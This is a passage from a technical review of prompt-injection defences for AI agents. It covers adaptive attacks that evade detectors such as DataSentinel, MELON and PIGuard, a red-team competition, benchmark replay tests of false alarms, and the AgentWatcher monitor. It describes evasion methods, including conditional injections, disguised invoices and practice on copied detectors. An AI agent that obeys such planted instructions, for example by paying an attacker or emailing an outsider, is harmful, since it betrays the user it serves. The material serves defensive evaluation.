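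Many successful injections contained no override phrase. They presented the attacker's action as a routine part of the user's task, such as making a record that company policy required. As with the EchoLeak email, a detector that receives only this text can't easily flag it without also flagging ordinary business documents.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that stacking more detectors doesn't solve the problem. They may be right, but they say they evaluated each defence in isolation, and give no separate success rates for stacks. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

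### DataSentinel's known-answer test

*DataSentinel* (2025) detects prompt injections by using a language model's susceptibility to them. The software generates a random secret key, typically seven characters long. It asks a separate detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the document to be checked. The document passes if the answer contains the key. Otherwise, the software flags the document, on the assumption that the model followed an instruction in it instead.

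The software chooses the key at random, so an attacker can't simply write it into the document. The developers also trained the detection model to be easily distracted by injections, including adaptive ones, but not by harmless text.

The test relies on an injection affecting the detection model and the protected model in the same way. The detection model has to repeat a key, while the protected model does the user's task. An attacker needs text that changes the protected model's behaviour but still lets the detection model repeat the key.

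Nasr and colleagues found such texts with reinforcement learning. In their test, the protected model had to either classify a text's sentiment or decide whether it was spam, and the attacker tried to make it do the other task. The successful text redefined what the labels meant and how to choose between them. It didn't tell the model to abandon its task, so the detection model still repeated the key.

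The attack got past DataSentinel in every case. The protected model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. This figure measures classification accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the agent results in the table.

Besides the verdict, the attacker had a score that included the probability the detection model assigned to the secret key, so it could tell when a text was getting closer to passing. Nasr and colleagues report that the attack failed almost completely at first, then improved suddenly once it found a few texts that partly worked. An attacker without those probabilities might have needed many more attempts. Keeping the real key secret wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker with a copy of the detection model could practise with any random key.

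### MELON's second run

*MELON* (2025) checks the agent's actions. It runs the model a second time with the same tool outputs but replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally requires no tools, such as summarising the outputs.

Suppose the user asks for the participants in a meeting, and the calendar entry contains an instruction to email an outsider. If the model tries to send the email in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason, because the second run didn't include it. MELON therefore attributes the call to the calendar entry.

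The software stores every tool call from the neutral run. It raises an alarm if a call *c* in the normal run is sufficiently similar to any stored call *h*:

similarity(c, h) > θ.

The threshold θ allows for small differences in the arguments. Storing earlier calls helps when the same malicious call appears at different steps in the two runs.

MELON works if the injection takes effect regardless of the user's task. If the injection takes effect only during the user's real task, the neutral run contains no matching call for MELON to find.

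Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without giving the search any details of how the defence worked. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios because it happened to find texts that caused the harmful call only in the normal run. When they gave it full details of MELON, it soon produced conditional injections that had a different effect if the model was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks never succeeded against MELON, but the search succeeded 89% of the time.

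Keeping the neutral task secret therefore offers limited protection. An operator could vary it from run to run, but an attacker can instead make an injection depend on the task the user is likely to request, without mentioning the neutral task.

### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, covering several models and defences. In each one, participants submitted text to go in a tool's output, then saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls and whether the attack had worked.

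Participants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They earned more points for shorter attacks, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. For each defence, the organisers chose one user task and one attacker goal and ran the pair with and without the defence.

Nasr and colleagues report that participants defeated every challenge. They collected 69 successful attacks on MELON, and 123 on detectors even in the strictest setting.

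People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many participants worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Prompt Guard 2, compared with 9.3% with no defence. The detector probably didn't make the agent weaker. Different people may have attempted the defended and undefended versions, and the prize for short attacks encouraged anyone with a working attack to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

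With MELON, the rate of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON seems to have made successful attacks much rarer in that challenge, though it didn't prevent them all.

### AutoDojo's smaller budget

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask, and learns only how often a planted text succeeds. This could be realistic when the attacker wants a payment, since they can count the payments that arrive.

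For each attacker goal, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviews earlier texts, ranked by their number of successes, and suggests why some worked better than others. It then writes one new text, and the software tests it on every user task in which the agent would read the planted field. This process repeats for six rounds, so if the agent would read the field in ten tasks, it takes 60 agent runs.

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped all the static attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 109 of 389 cases (28.0%), compared with 52.4% without a detector. PIGuard also lowered the share of user tasks completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

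Of the 109 successes, 81 were in AgentDojo's banking tasks. In one of these, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed the obvious instructions from the static version of the attack, so the agent had no injected instructions to follow. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary invoice with a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard removed nothing, and the agent paid the attacker.

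Attacks like this work best when the user leaves decisions to the document. Against PIGuard, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything and 54.2% of cases where the document determined what to do. The second figure is based on only 24 cases, but the agent without a defence was also more vulnerable in such cases.

The success rate also depends heavily on the agent's model. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. On Haiku, they succeeded only 1.8% of the time even without a defence.

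### Why the figures differ

PIGuard let through 71% of attacks in one study, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 4.6% in another, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tasks also differed, and the way each study counted success matters too. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any query succeeded. Ma and colleagues took the best new text from the search and measured how many user tasks it compromised.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

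1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The same agent could therefore have an attack success rate of 1% or 63%, depending on what the researchers count. Real attempts are not independent, but the gap is still large in practice. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, one method succeeded in 4.7% of individual tests on GPT-5 but succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs over four separate optimisation runs.

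Attack budgets also vary widely. *AttriGuard* (2026) allows 200 evaluations per case and gives the attacker a description of the defence. *CoER* (2026) tests an attacker model that can use at most three injections.

| Test | Information available to the attacker | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | Agent's output, detector's flag and score | 800 queries |
| *AttriGuard* | Description of the defence, blocked calls | 200 evaluations |
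| Ma and colleagues | Number of successes | 6 rounds |
| *CoER* | Earlier attempts and the agent's reactions | 3 injections |
| Shire and Kim | None | No rewriting |

A larger attack budget doesn't always help much. Doubling AutoDojo's rounds from 6 to 12 raised attack success against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%, and Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100–200 queries. The attacker's ability also matters. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that shared notes and their best texts. Every model they tested became significantly less resistant as the attacker's capabilities improved, and the strongest attackers had some success against even the most robust models. They tested the models without outside detectors. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless tool calls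 unrelated to the user's task, which a model may be less likely to refuse than a theft.

More feedback can make an attack less successful. When Ma and colleagues also gave the attacker's model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model had concentrated on getting past PIGuard and weakened the instruction to the agent. In *CoER*, by contrast, feedback raised attack success on an undefended model from 29.6% to 38.8%. That attacker had been trained to use feedback, which may explain the difference.

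A defence that survives an adaptive test may still be insecure, because the search may have missed a method that works. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. The model resisted in only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique, so the general search had evidently not made full use of that technique.

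### Whether real attackers have these resources

Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that tests like theirs differ from real attacks, because a real attacker rarely knows the details of the target system and risks discovery with every failed attempt. Someone who emails 50 versions of an injection to one company may alert its security team, and may never find out whether a detector blocked the emails or the agent simply didn't read them. Damianakis and Psounis therefore say that their success rates don't estimate the risk from real attacks, and report results by the number of attempts.

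The main reply is that an attacker can practise on a private copy of the detector. Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard are all available to download, and prompt-shield's rules are public. The attacker can test thousands of rewrites on the copy, then send the victim only one that has already passed.

An attacker who has a copy of the detector still needs text that works on the agent's model, with its tools and instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used gradients to optimise strings on Qwen3-4B, then tested them on other models. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readable text may transfer better, and an attacker can often buy access to the same commercial model or agent. A company's private tools and documents are harder to reproduce.

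The attacker may not know the user's request either. In the same study, researchers optimised readable injections over a set of tasks so that they would work on new ones. The training set included no travel tasks, but the injections transferred well to them on Qwen3-4B. On GPT-5, they never succeeded on travel tasks.

A limit on attempts per victim also matters less when there are many victims. An attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 agents, with a 1% chance of success each time, can expect about ten successes. A public web page or product review can reach many agents without the attacker sending anything further. The limit is a much greater obstacle for an attacker who wants one particular victim.

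Large-budget tests are therefore most useful for finding out whether a defence can fail, and small-budget tests for estimating how often it would. An operator needs both, and some idea of who might attack.

### Rate limits, hidden scores and private backends

Rate limits can reduce attack success if they apply to the attacker's attempts. In the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches against PIGuard needed more than 46 queries, so a limit of 46 would have lowered attack success from 71% to about 36%. For Prompt Guard 2, a limit of 21 would have lowered it from 94% to about 47%. These success rates are still high, and rate limits don't stop an attacker from practising on a downloaded copy of the detector.

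In indirect injection, the victim's account makes the requests to the agent and the attacker only supplies content, so the limit also has to apply to the source of that content. An operator would have to count suspicious emails or documents by sender or website, but an attacker can use several senders or websites.

Operators can hide a detector's scores with little downside, since the agent's software needs only the verdict and the scores can still be logged. This gives the attacker less information, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded without any scores. The attacker can also get scores from a similar open detector, as Hackett and colleagues did to attack Azure Prompt Shield.

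An operator could make a detector harder to copy by training it on internal data and keeping its weights and threshold secret. The attacker would then have to hope that a text optimised on another detector also passes this one. But private weights help much less if the attacker can send the detector unlimited queries. Model Armor is proprietary, and the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these studies tested a private detector that the attacker could neither copy nor query.

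The MELON results give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. On Llama 3.3 70B, keeping the defence's design from the attacker lowered attack success from 95% to 76%. An operator who relied on secrecy would lose most of that benefit once the design became known. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers full details of the defence, which an operator can do before deployment while still withholding them from the public.

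The operator also can't hide every successful attack. An attacker who wants money or data knows the text worked when the money or data arrives, and can reuse that text on other agents with the same defence.

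## Fifteen detectors swapped into the same agent position

A shared interface makes it easy to swap detectors, and many operators choose among them by published benchmark scores. Liu tested whether those scores predict how a detector behaves at a tool-result gate by running fifteen detectors and two LLM judges on the same tool outputs.

The Mozilla.ai article *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* is an example of the usual practice. It found PIGuard effective against indirect injections. The test used emails and tables from BIPIA, all containing injections, and about 11,000 ordinary chat prompts as the harmless examples. PIGuard's F1 score was 0.86 with the emails and 0.91 with the tables.

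Those scores don't show how many false alarms there were. The published precision and recall imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The table test had twice as many injected texts as harmless ones, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.80. The test also included no harmless emails or tables, so it couldn't measure whether PIGuard would let them through.

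### Replaying known-correct tool calls

To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo includes a sequence of correct tool calls for each user task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and saved each output exactly as an agent would receive it. For the calendar task described earlier, this meant looking up the day's events and saving the records. The 97 tasks produced 339 harmless outputs.

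Liu then put an attack text into every field of the simulated data that AgentDojo marks as open to attackers, and ran the same calls again. Comparing the two runs gives the labels:

```
for task in tasks:
    clean    = replay(task.calls, original_data)
    attacked = replay(task.calls, data_with_attack)
    for before, after in pairs(clean, attacked):
        if after == before: label after "harmless"
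        else:               label after "injected"
```

Liu tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text, but it labelled every output with one common attack as harmless. AgentDojo formats its outputs as YAML text, which changed the line breaks in longer attacks, so the search didn't find a match. A detector that correctly flagged the mislabelled outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

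The main AgentDojo test used three attack templates and had 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. The test ran each template through the same 339 calls, so the harmless set contains only 195 different outputs, each counted three times. It includes only outputs that no planted text reached, which leaves out the harmless emails and reviews that a gate most needs to let through.

This omission probably matters, because PIGuard's published rates imply that, when the outputs were clean, it flagged 39 of those 195 (20%) but 61 of the other 144 (42%). The AgentDojo detection rates at 1% FPR could therefore overstate how well a detector would perform as a gate that handles a lot of outside text.

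The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks, this time in JSON. Liu created 584 injected outputs by planting InjecAgent's 62 instructions in product names, which an outside seller might write. The harmless outputs include clean product records. The BIPIA test had 1,200 clean emails, tables and code answers, and 2,435 versions with injections.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

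The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. PIGuard, Protect AI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 were also in the adaptive tests described earlier. Prismor's *prompt-guard-1.5b* is a small language model fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled prompts. Wolf Defender and the Horizon-Labs detector are 2026 classifiers built for the outside text that agents read.

The false-positive rates are for clean outputs at each detector's default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's outputs. For the TPR columns, Liu set a separate threshold for each benchmark.

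| Detector | AgentDojo FPR | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo TPR at 1% FPR | τ-bench FPR | τ-bench tasks blocked | τ-bench TPR at 1% FPR | BIPIA TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
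| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs, where it ranked thirteenth of fifteen. Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, with 82.2% and 100%, but caught only 37.7% on BIPIA.

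PIGuard gives high scores to many AgentDojo injections, but some harmless outputs score just as high. The harmless password confirmation mentioned earlier got the maximum score. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. To flag only 1% of harmless outputs, the threshold has to be above almost all of their scores, and very few injections score higher than that.

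Nasr and colleagues questioned whether PIGuard would keep its advantage against adaptive attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate. Liu's test supports their doubt, because PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's static attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are reversed and around 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings by detection rate, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen detectors, even 0.28 could be due to chance.

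Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, about five in six pairs of detectors came in the same order on both. The rates themselves still changed a lot. Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%, and the first Prompt Guard's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. An operator can therefore use a test on one agent's outputs to help make a shortlist, but not to predict how many false alarms to expect on another agent.

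Tests on ordinary prose are even less useful for this. Protect AI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench.

Changing the attack template within AgentDojo made less difference than changing the benchmark. With five other templates, the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 82.2% to 87.9% for Horizon-Labs, from 72.2% to 79.4% for Prismor and from 2.1% to 7.9% for PIGuard.

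Some of these figures depend on very few outputs. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but its true rate could still be about 1%. The AgentDojo detection test has only 195 different harmless outputs, so one or two high scores determine the 1% threshold, which makes some detection rates very uncertain. For example, one LLM judge caught 55.3% of AgentDojo injections, with a plausible range of 27–75%.

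### From false alarms to blocked tasks

AgentDojo's 339 outputs over 97 tasks average about 3.5 per task. If every task had 3.5 outputs and PIGuard's false alarms were independent, the share of tasks blocked would be

1 − (1 − 0.295)^3.5 ≈ 71%.

The measured share was 59.8%, or 58 of the 97 tasks. One reason for the gap is that tasks differ in length. Suppose half the tasks had one output and half had six, which still averages 3.5. PIGuard would block 29.5% of the short tasks and 88% of the long ones, for an overall share of about 59%. Extra outputs in a long task add little to the overall share because PIGuard has probably already blocked the task on an earlier output.

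False alarms also cluster in certain tasks. PIGuard flagged 100 outputs and blocked 58 tasks, while Protect AI v2 flagged 102 outputs and blocked 67. PIGuard's false alarms must have been concentrated in fewer tasks, since both detectors received the same tasks and task length therefore can't explain the difference. The FPR alone doesn't show this, so an operator has to count the blocked tasks.

The replay assumes that the user's task always fails when the detector flags an output. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran live GPT-4o agents with AgentDojo's built-in detector, Protect AI's classifier. With no attacks, adding the detector reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 83.0% to 41.5%. On τ-bench, what appears to be the same detector reduced it from 51.7% to 6.9%.

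The replay gives a rough idea of these losses. It found that Protect AI v2 left 30.9% of AgentDojo tasks and 19.7% of τ-bench tasks unblocked. If blocking were unrelated to difficulty, the live agents should have completed about

83.0% × 0.309 ≈ 26% and 51.7% × 0.197 ≈ 10%.

The AgentDojo agent did better than this, probably because it could sometimes finish without the missing output. A password change, for example, has already happened by the time the detector withholds the confirmation. The τ-bench agent did slightly worse, perhaps because a live agent makes more calls than the reference solution, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

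### What the detectors had seen in training

To find out why the rankings changed, Liu examined the training data of PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, the only two detectors whose developers had published enough of it. For PIGuard, Liu searched the training set for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA document, ignoring spacing and capitalization.

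BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training set contained 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. It also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code documents.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024; a different Liu), titled with PIGuard's earlier name, discloses that the training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples, half of them with injections. The 95.1% in the table covers only attacks from the test half, and including the other half raises it only to 97.9%. But both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of documents, so PIGuard's BIPIA score measures how well it does on material similar to its training data.

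PIGuard's training data also included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, though in a different form, as 111 short prompts that each paired an attack with a generic task sentence. Liu had planted all 62 instructions in τ-bench product names, so familiar and new attacks could be compared in the same setting. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. Only nine instructions were new, so training on an instruction may still have helped slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely.

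This result makes sense because a classifier learns to use whatever separates its injected training examples from its harmless ones. In a short prompt, the attack makes up much of the text, but in a product record, the same instruction is surrounded by field names and data that also affect the score. Training on short prompts doesn't teach the classifier to ignore that surrounding text.

PIGuard's training data may also explain its false alarms on records. Li and Liu noticed that formats such as JSON and CSV were rare in public datasets, so they generated 435 more examples in 17 formats, all of them injections. A classifier trained on these could learn to treat brackets and field names as signs of an attack. On NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that Li and Liu created, the classifier passed 75.2% of prompts when trained without these examples and 64.3% when trained with them.

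They then tried to correct the classifier's bias towards particular words. They ran each token in its vocabulary through the classifier separately and collected those it flagged as attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. The retrained classifier passed 87.3% of the harmless prompts, compared with 56.6% for Protect AI v2. Yet the two detectors have almost the same FPR on AgentDojo outputs, because learning that a word like "ignore" can be harmless in a sentence didn't teach the classifier to recognize harmless database records.

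Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five sources that contain injections in documents or tool responses and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions. The training examples resemble the agent benchmarks only in that both have instructions planted inside other text. The search could find only exact copies, so paraphrased attacks might still be present.

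Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The comparison of familiar and new attacks supports this fairly well for PIGuard. The evidence from the other detectors is weaker because they also differ in size, underlying model and the length of text they accept. Sheltron, a small detector trained on agent inputs, caught 95.2% of injections on τ-bench but only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2, whose documentation mentions no agent data, caught more than half on both.

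The form of an attack can also match a detector's training data. AgentDojo's templates are commands addressed to a model, much like the direct prompts Prismor was trained on. This probably explains why Prismor caught 72.2% of them but only 15.2% of the attacks in τ-bench product names. Its documentation lists injections inside reviews and emails as a known weakness.

Similar problems can arise even when no test example appears in the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 datasets, of which six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier trained on a mixture of them could get many answers right by learning to recognise which dataset an example came from. The study therefore also tests classifiers on datasets left out of training, and Liu reports that they scored lower on these.

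### Field names, source labels and the user's task

An operator can reduce some false alarms by changing the detector's input. When Liu removed the YAML field names and gave PIGuard only the values, its FPR in the main AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%. Its TPR at the default threshold barely changed, at 74.3% compared with 73.1%. Stripping the markup from README files reduced PIGuard's FPR on them from 24.6% to 5.6%.

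Removing field names did not make PIGuard or Protect AI v2 a good detector for this agent. Without them, PIGuard caught 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false positive rate, and Protect AI v2 caught 13.2%. Removing field names can also let injections through, because an outsider who supplies a spreadsheet or JSON file may control the column or field names too. Removing them is safest when the agent's own software sets them.

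Sheltron accepts special tokens before the text that label its role, trust level and source type. When Liu changed the source type from "other" to "tool result", the false positive rate on τ-bench dropped to 4.4%, compared with 85.6% before the change. On AgentDojo it dropped to 10.6%, compared with 28.6%. A wrapper that left out the source type would make Sheltron almost unusable on τ-bench at its default threshold. The sample code in Sheltron's documentation replaces any of these special tokens that appear in the text itself, so that an attacker can't forge the labels.

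The label helped much less once the threshold was set for a 1% FPR. Sheltron's TPR rose from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench but fell from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo. The label seems to have changed the scores of both injections and harmless text without making the two much easier to separate.

Liu also tried giving Sheltron the user's request in a separate trusted segment. On AgentDojo, its FPR rose from 10.6% to 26.0% and its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, its FPR rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

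The AUROC still rose from 0.86 to 0.91. It is the chance that a randomly chosen injected text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An operator who compared only AUROC would have chosen the version that caught fewer injections at a usable threshold. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use of the request, so the classifier may never have been trained on such inputs.

### Two judges and the attacks they missed

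The LLM judges are better able to use the request, because a general language model can understand a question about whether a text fits a task. Liu used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as judges. At a 1% false positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench, and the Llama judge caught 55.3% on AgentDojo and 78.3% on τ-bench. Llama's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so Llama can't have memorised the benchmark.

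Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender caught more injections than the judges on both benchmarks, although each has only 308 million parameters and neither received the user's request. The judges have more than 20 times as many parameters and have to run on every tool output. On this evidence, a general model of that size isn't worth the extra compute if a suitable trained detector is available, but Liu didn't test larger judges.

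On BIPIA, the Qwen judge caught only 14.9% of injections and the Llama judge only 8.3%. BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, and the results for each group help explain these low rates. The Qwen judge caught 61–69% of the attacks on code tasks but only 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's own question, for example by reversing the answer's text. Liu's prompt has the judge check for unrequested actions or tasks, and a changed answer may not count as either.

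Nearly every detector missed most of the attacks that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93%, the first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and the others caught at most 20%. AgentDojo would not have revealed this weakness, because all its attacks aim at actions such as sending money or files.

Liu tried only one prompt. A broader question might catch more attacks on the answer itself, but it could also flag ordinary emails that ask for a reply in a certain format.

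### Testing a replacement backend

Before replacing a backend, an operator can apply the replay method to their own agent by rerunning the tool calls from several hundred completed tasks. The calls should run on a copy of the data, since some would otherwise send real emails or payments. The copy needs a fixed clock and fixed record numbers. Without these, outputs would differ between runs even when nothing was injected, and the comparison would label them as injected.

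The clean outputs then serve as harmless examples. Unlike benchmark outputs, they may already contain a real injection, so someone should check the ones that detectors score highest. To make injected examples, the operator plants instructions in fields that outsiders can write to and repeats the calls. The harmless set should keep the clean versions of those fields to avoid the gap in the AgentDojo test.

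Next, the operator resets the threshold. NeuralTrust ships *prompt-guard-oss-small*, another open detector, with a threshold chosen for a 1% FPR, but warns in the documentation that this rate may not hold on production data. An operator can avoid setting the threshold on the test data, as Liu did, by using half of the tasks to choose it and the other half to measure both error rates. Splitting by task rather than by output keeps related records in the same half.

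The threshold can also come directly from the share of tasks that the operator is willing to block. If that share is 2% and a task has 3.5 outputs, the independence formula gives an FPR per output of

1 − 0.98^(1/3.5) ≈ 0.6%.

A more reliable method is to take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold so that only 2% of these scores exceed it. This accounts for differences in task length and for clustered false alarms. It needs many tasks, because with AgentDojo's 97 the threshold would depend on two of them.

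With the threshold set, the operator counts the blocked tasks in the other half and runs the live agent on a sample to see how many it can still finish. In runs with planted attacks, some failures come from the benchmark itself. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill, and that some of the benchmark's scoring is too strict. After they corrected both problems, an agent with no defence completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%. An operator using the original version could blame the detector for tasks that no agent could have completed.

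The audit of training data mainly helps the operator decide how far to trust published scores. If the detector was trained on the benchmark, or on text from the same generator, a high score there is weak evidence that it will work on new material. The operator should also look for harmless examples in the formats that the agent reads, since PIGuard's added structured examples were all injections. Most developers don't publish enough data for these checks. Wolf Defender's training data isn't public, for instance, and a test in its documentation was built from AgentDojo's attacks. In such cases, the operator can write new attacks after the detector's release and test it on those.

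The last step is to run adaptive tests on the detectors that remain. Liu used only static attacks and simulated tools, so the results don't show how Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender would perform against an attacker who rewrites the text. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well in Liu's tests, but the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues usually evaded it.

Operators can start by testing a detector with simple, hand-written attacks before running an automated search. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. AgentDojo's own attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. Where it failed, they tried seven fixed, hand-written templates that disguise the injection as ordinary metadata, which raised the total success rate to 72.0%. An automated attacker with ten rounds of rewriting then added only 3.5 percentage points.

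## Detectors that use the agent's task, actions or internal activations

The detectors in Liu's test received a tool output and, in a few cases, the user's request, but nothing about what the agent did next. Claude Code's action classifier receives the proposed action, but not the text that may have caused it. A detector that received both the text and the action could check whether the text led to the action.

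*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives the main argument for using the agent's task, actions or internal activations to detect injections. A detector that examines only retrieved text relies on something the attacker controls and can reword without changing the attack's goal. In principle, the action itself, or the text's effect inside the model, should be harder to disguise.

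### One email task in AgentWatcher

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an email containing meeting notes and send a summary to their boss. An attacker has added a line to the notes asking the agent to send a copy to an outside address. The agent reads the email and proposes to send the summary to both the boss and the outside address.

AgentWatcher, the detector by Wang and colleagues, checks that proposal before the email goes out:

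1. The software gives a language model the user's task, all the tool outputs so far and the proposed action. It records the attention weights, which are numbers that control how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes a later one.
2. For each token in the tool outputs, it averages the attention from the action's tokens.
3. It finds the 10-token window with the highest average and keeps it, along with 150 tokens before it and 50 after. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, or 630 tokens at most.
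4. A second model, the monitor, receives those passages, the proposed action, a one-sentence summary of the task and a list of rules. It writes a short explanation and answers either "No" or "Yes" with the injected text.
5. If the answer is yes, the software can stop the agent and warn the user.

For a model with *L* layers and *H* attention heads per layer, and an action of *n* tokens, the importance of context token *i* in step 2 is

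importance(i) = (1 / LHn) Σ attention(i, j, h, l),

where the sum covers every action token *j*, head *h* and layer *l*.

Ten of the monitor's rules describe injections, such as text that adds work to the task or is meant to control payments. Three more rules, which apply to agents that use tools, list exceptions. One of these treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named.

The extra recipient clearly breaks the rule on added work, but the exception could also apply because the user told the agent to use this email. An attacker who controls the source the user named could benefit from that conflict. The monitor may also be unable to tell who wrote a passage, because the sender's name could be outside the 630 tokens.

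### What AgentWatcher's parts contribute

Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. It reduced the success rates of two static attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Results were similar with six other agent models, where task completion fell by at most 4 percentage points.

The attention step made little difference on AgentDojo. When the monitor received the whole context instead of three passages, the attack success rates were the same and the agent completed 70% of tasks. The step helped more on a code-completion dataset with longer inputs, where it reduced one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%. A monitor without special training did nearly as well, and so did rules written by a language model. Most of the benefit on AgentDojo therefore seems to come from giving a reasonably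 capable monitor the task, the text and the action. Wang and colleagues didn't test the monitor without the action, so it isn't clear how much the action helps.

A high attention weight doesn't prove that a passage caused the agent's action, although the selected text has been described as causally influential. For commercial agents such as GPT-4o-mini, the weights come from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, which didn't choose the action.

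AgentWatcher can also stop an agent that is behaving properly. It uses the agent's action to choose which text to read, but its monitor is instructed to report an injection in that text even when the action is correct. In one false alarm, a user had asked for a pencil set, and the agent was entering a one-time password to complete the purchase. The monitor flagged an email in which someone called Alice asked for a light bulb and supplied her account details, although the agent had not acted on her request.

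Each check takes 8.2 seconds on an A100. An average AgentDojo task has 3.5 tool outputs, so checking every output would add about 29 seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or accessing credentials.

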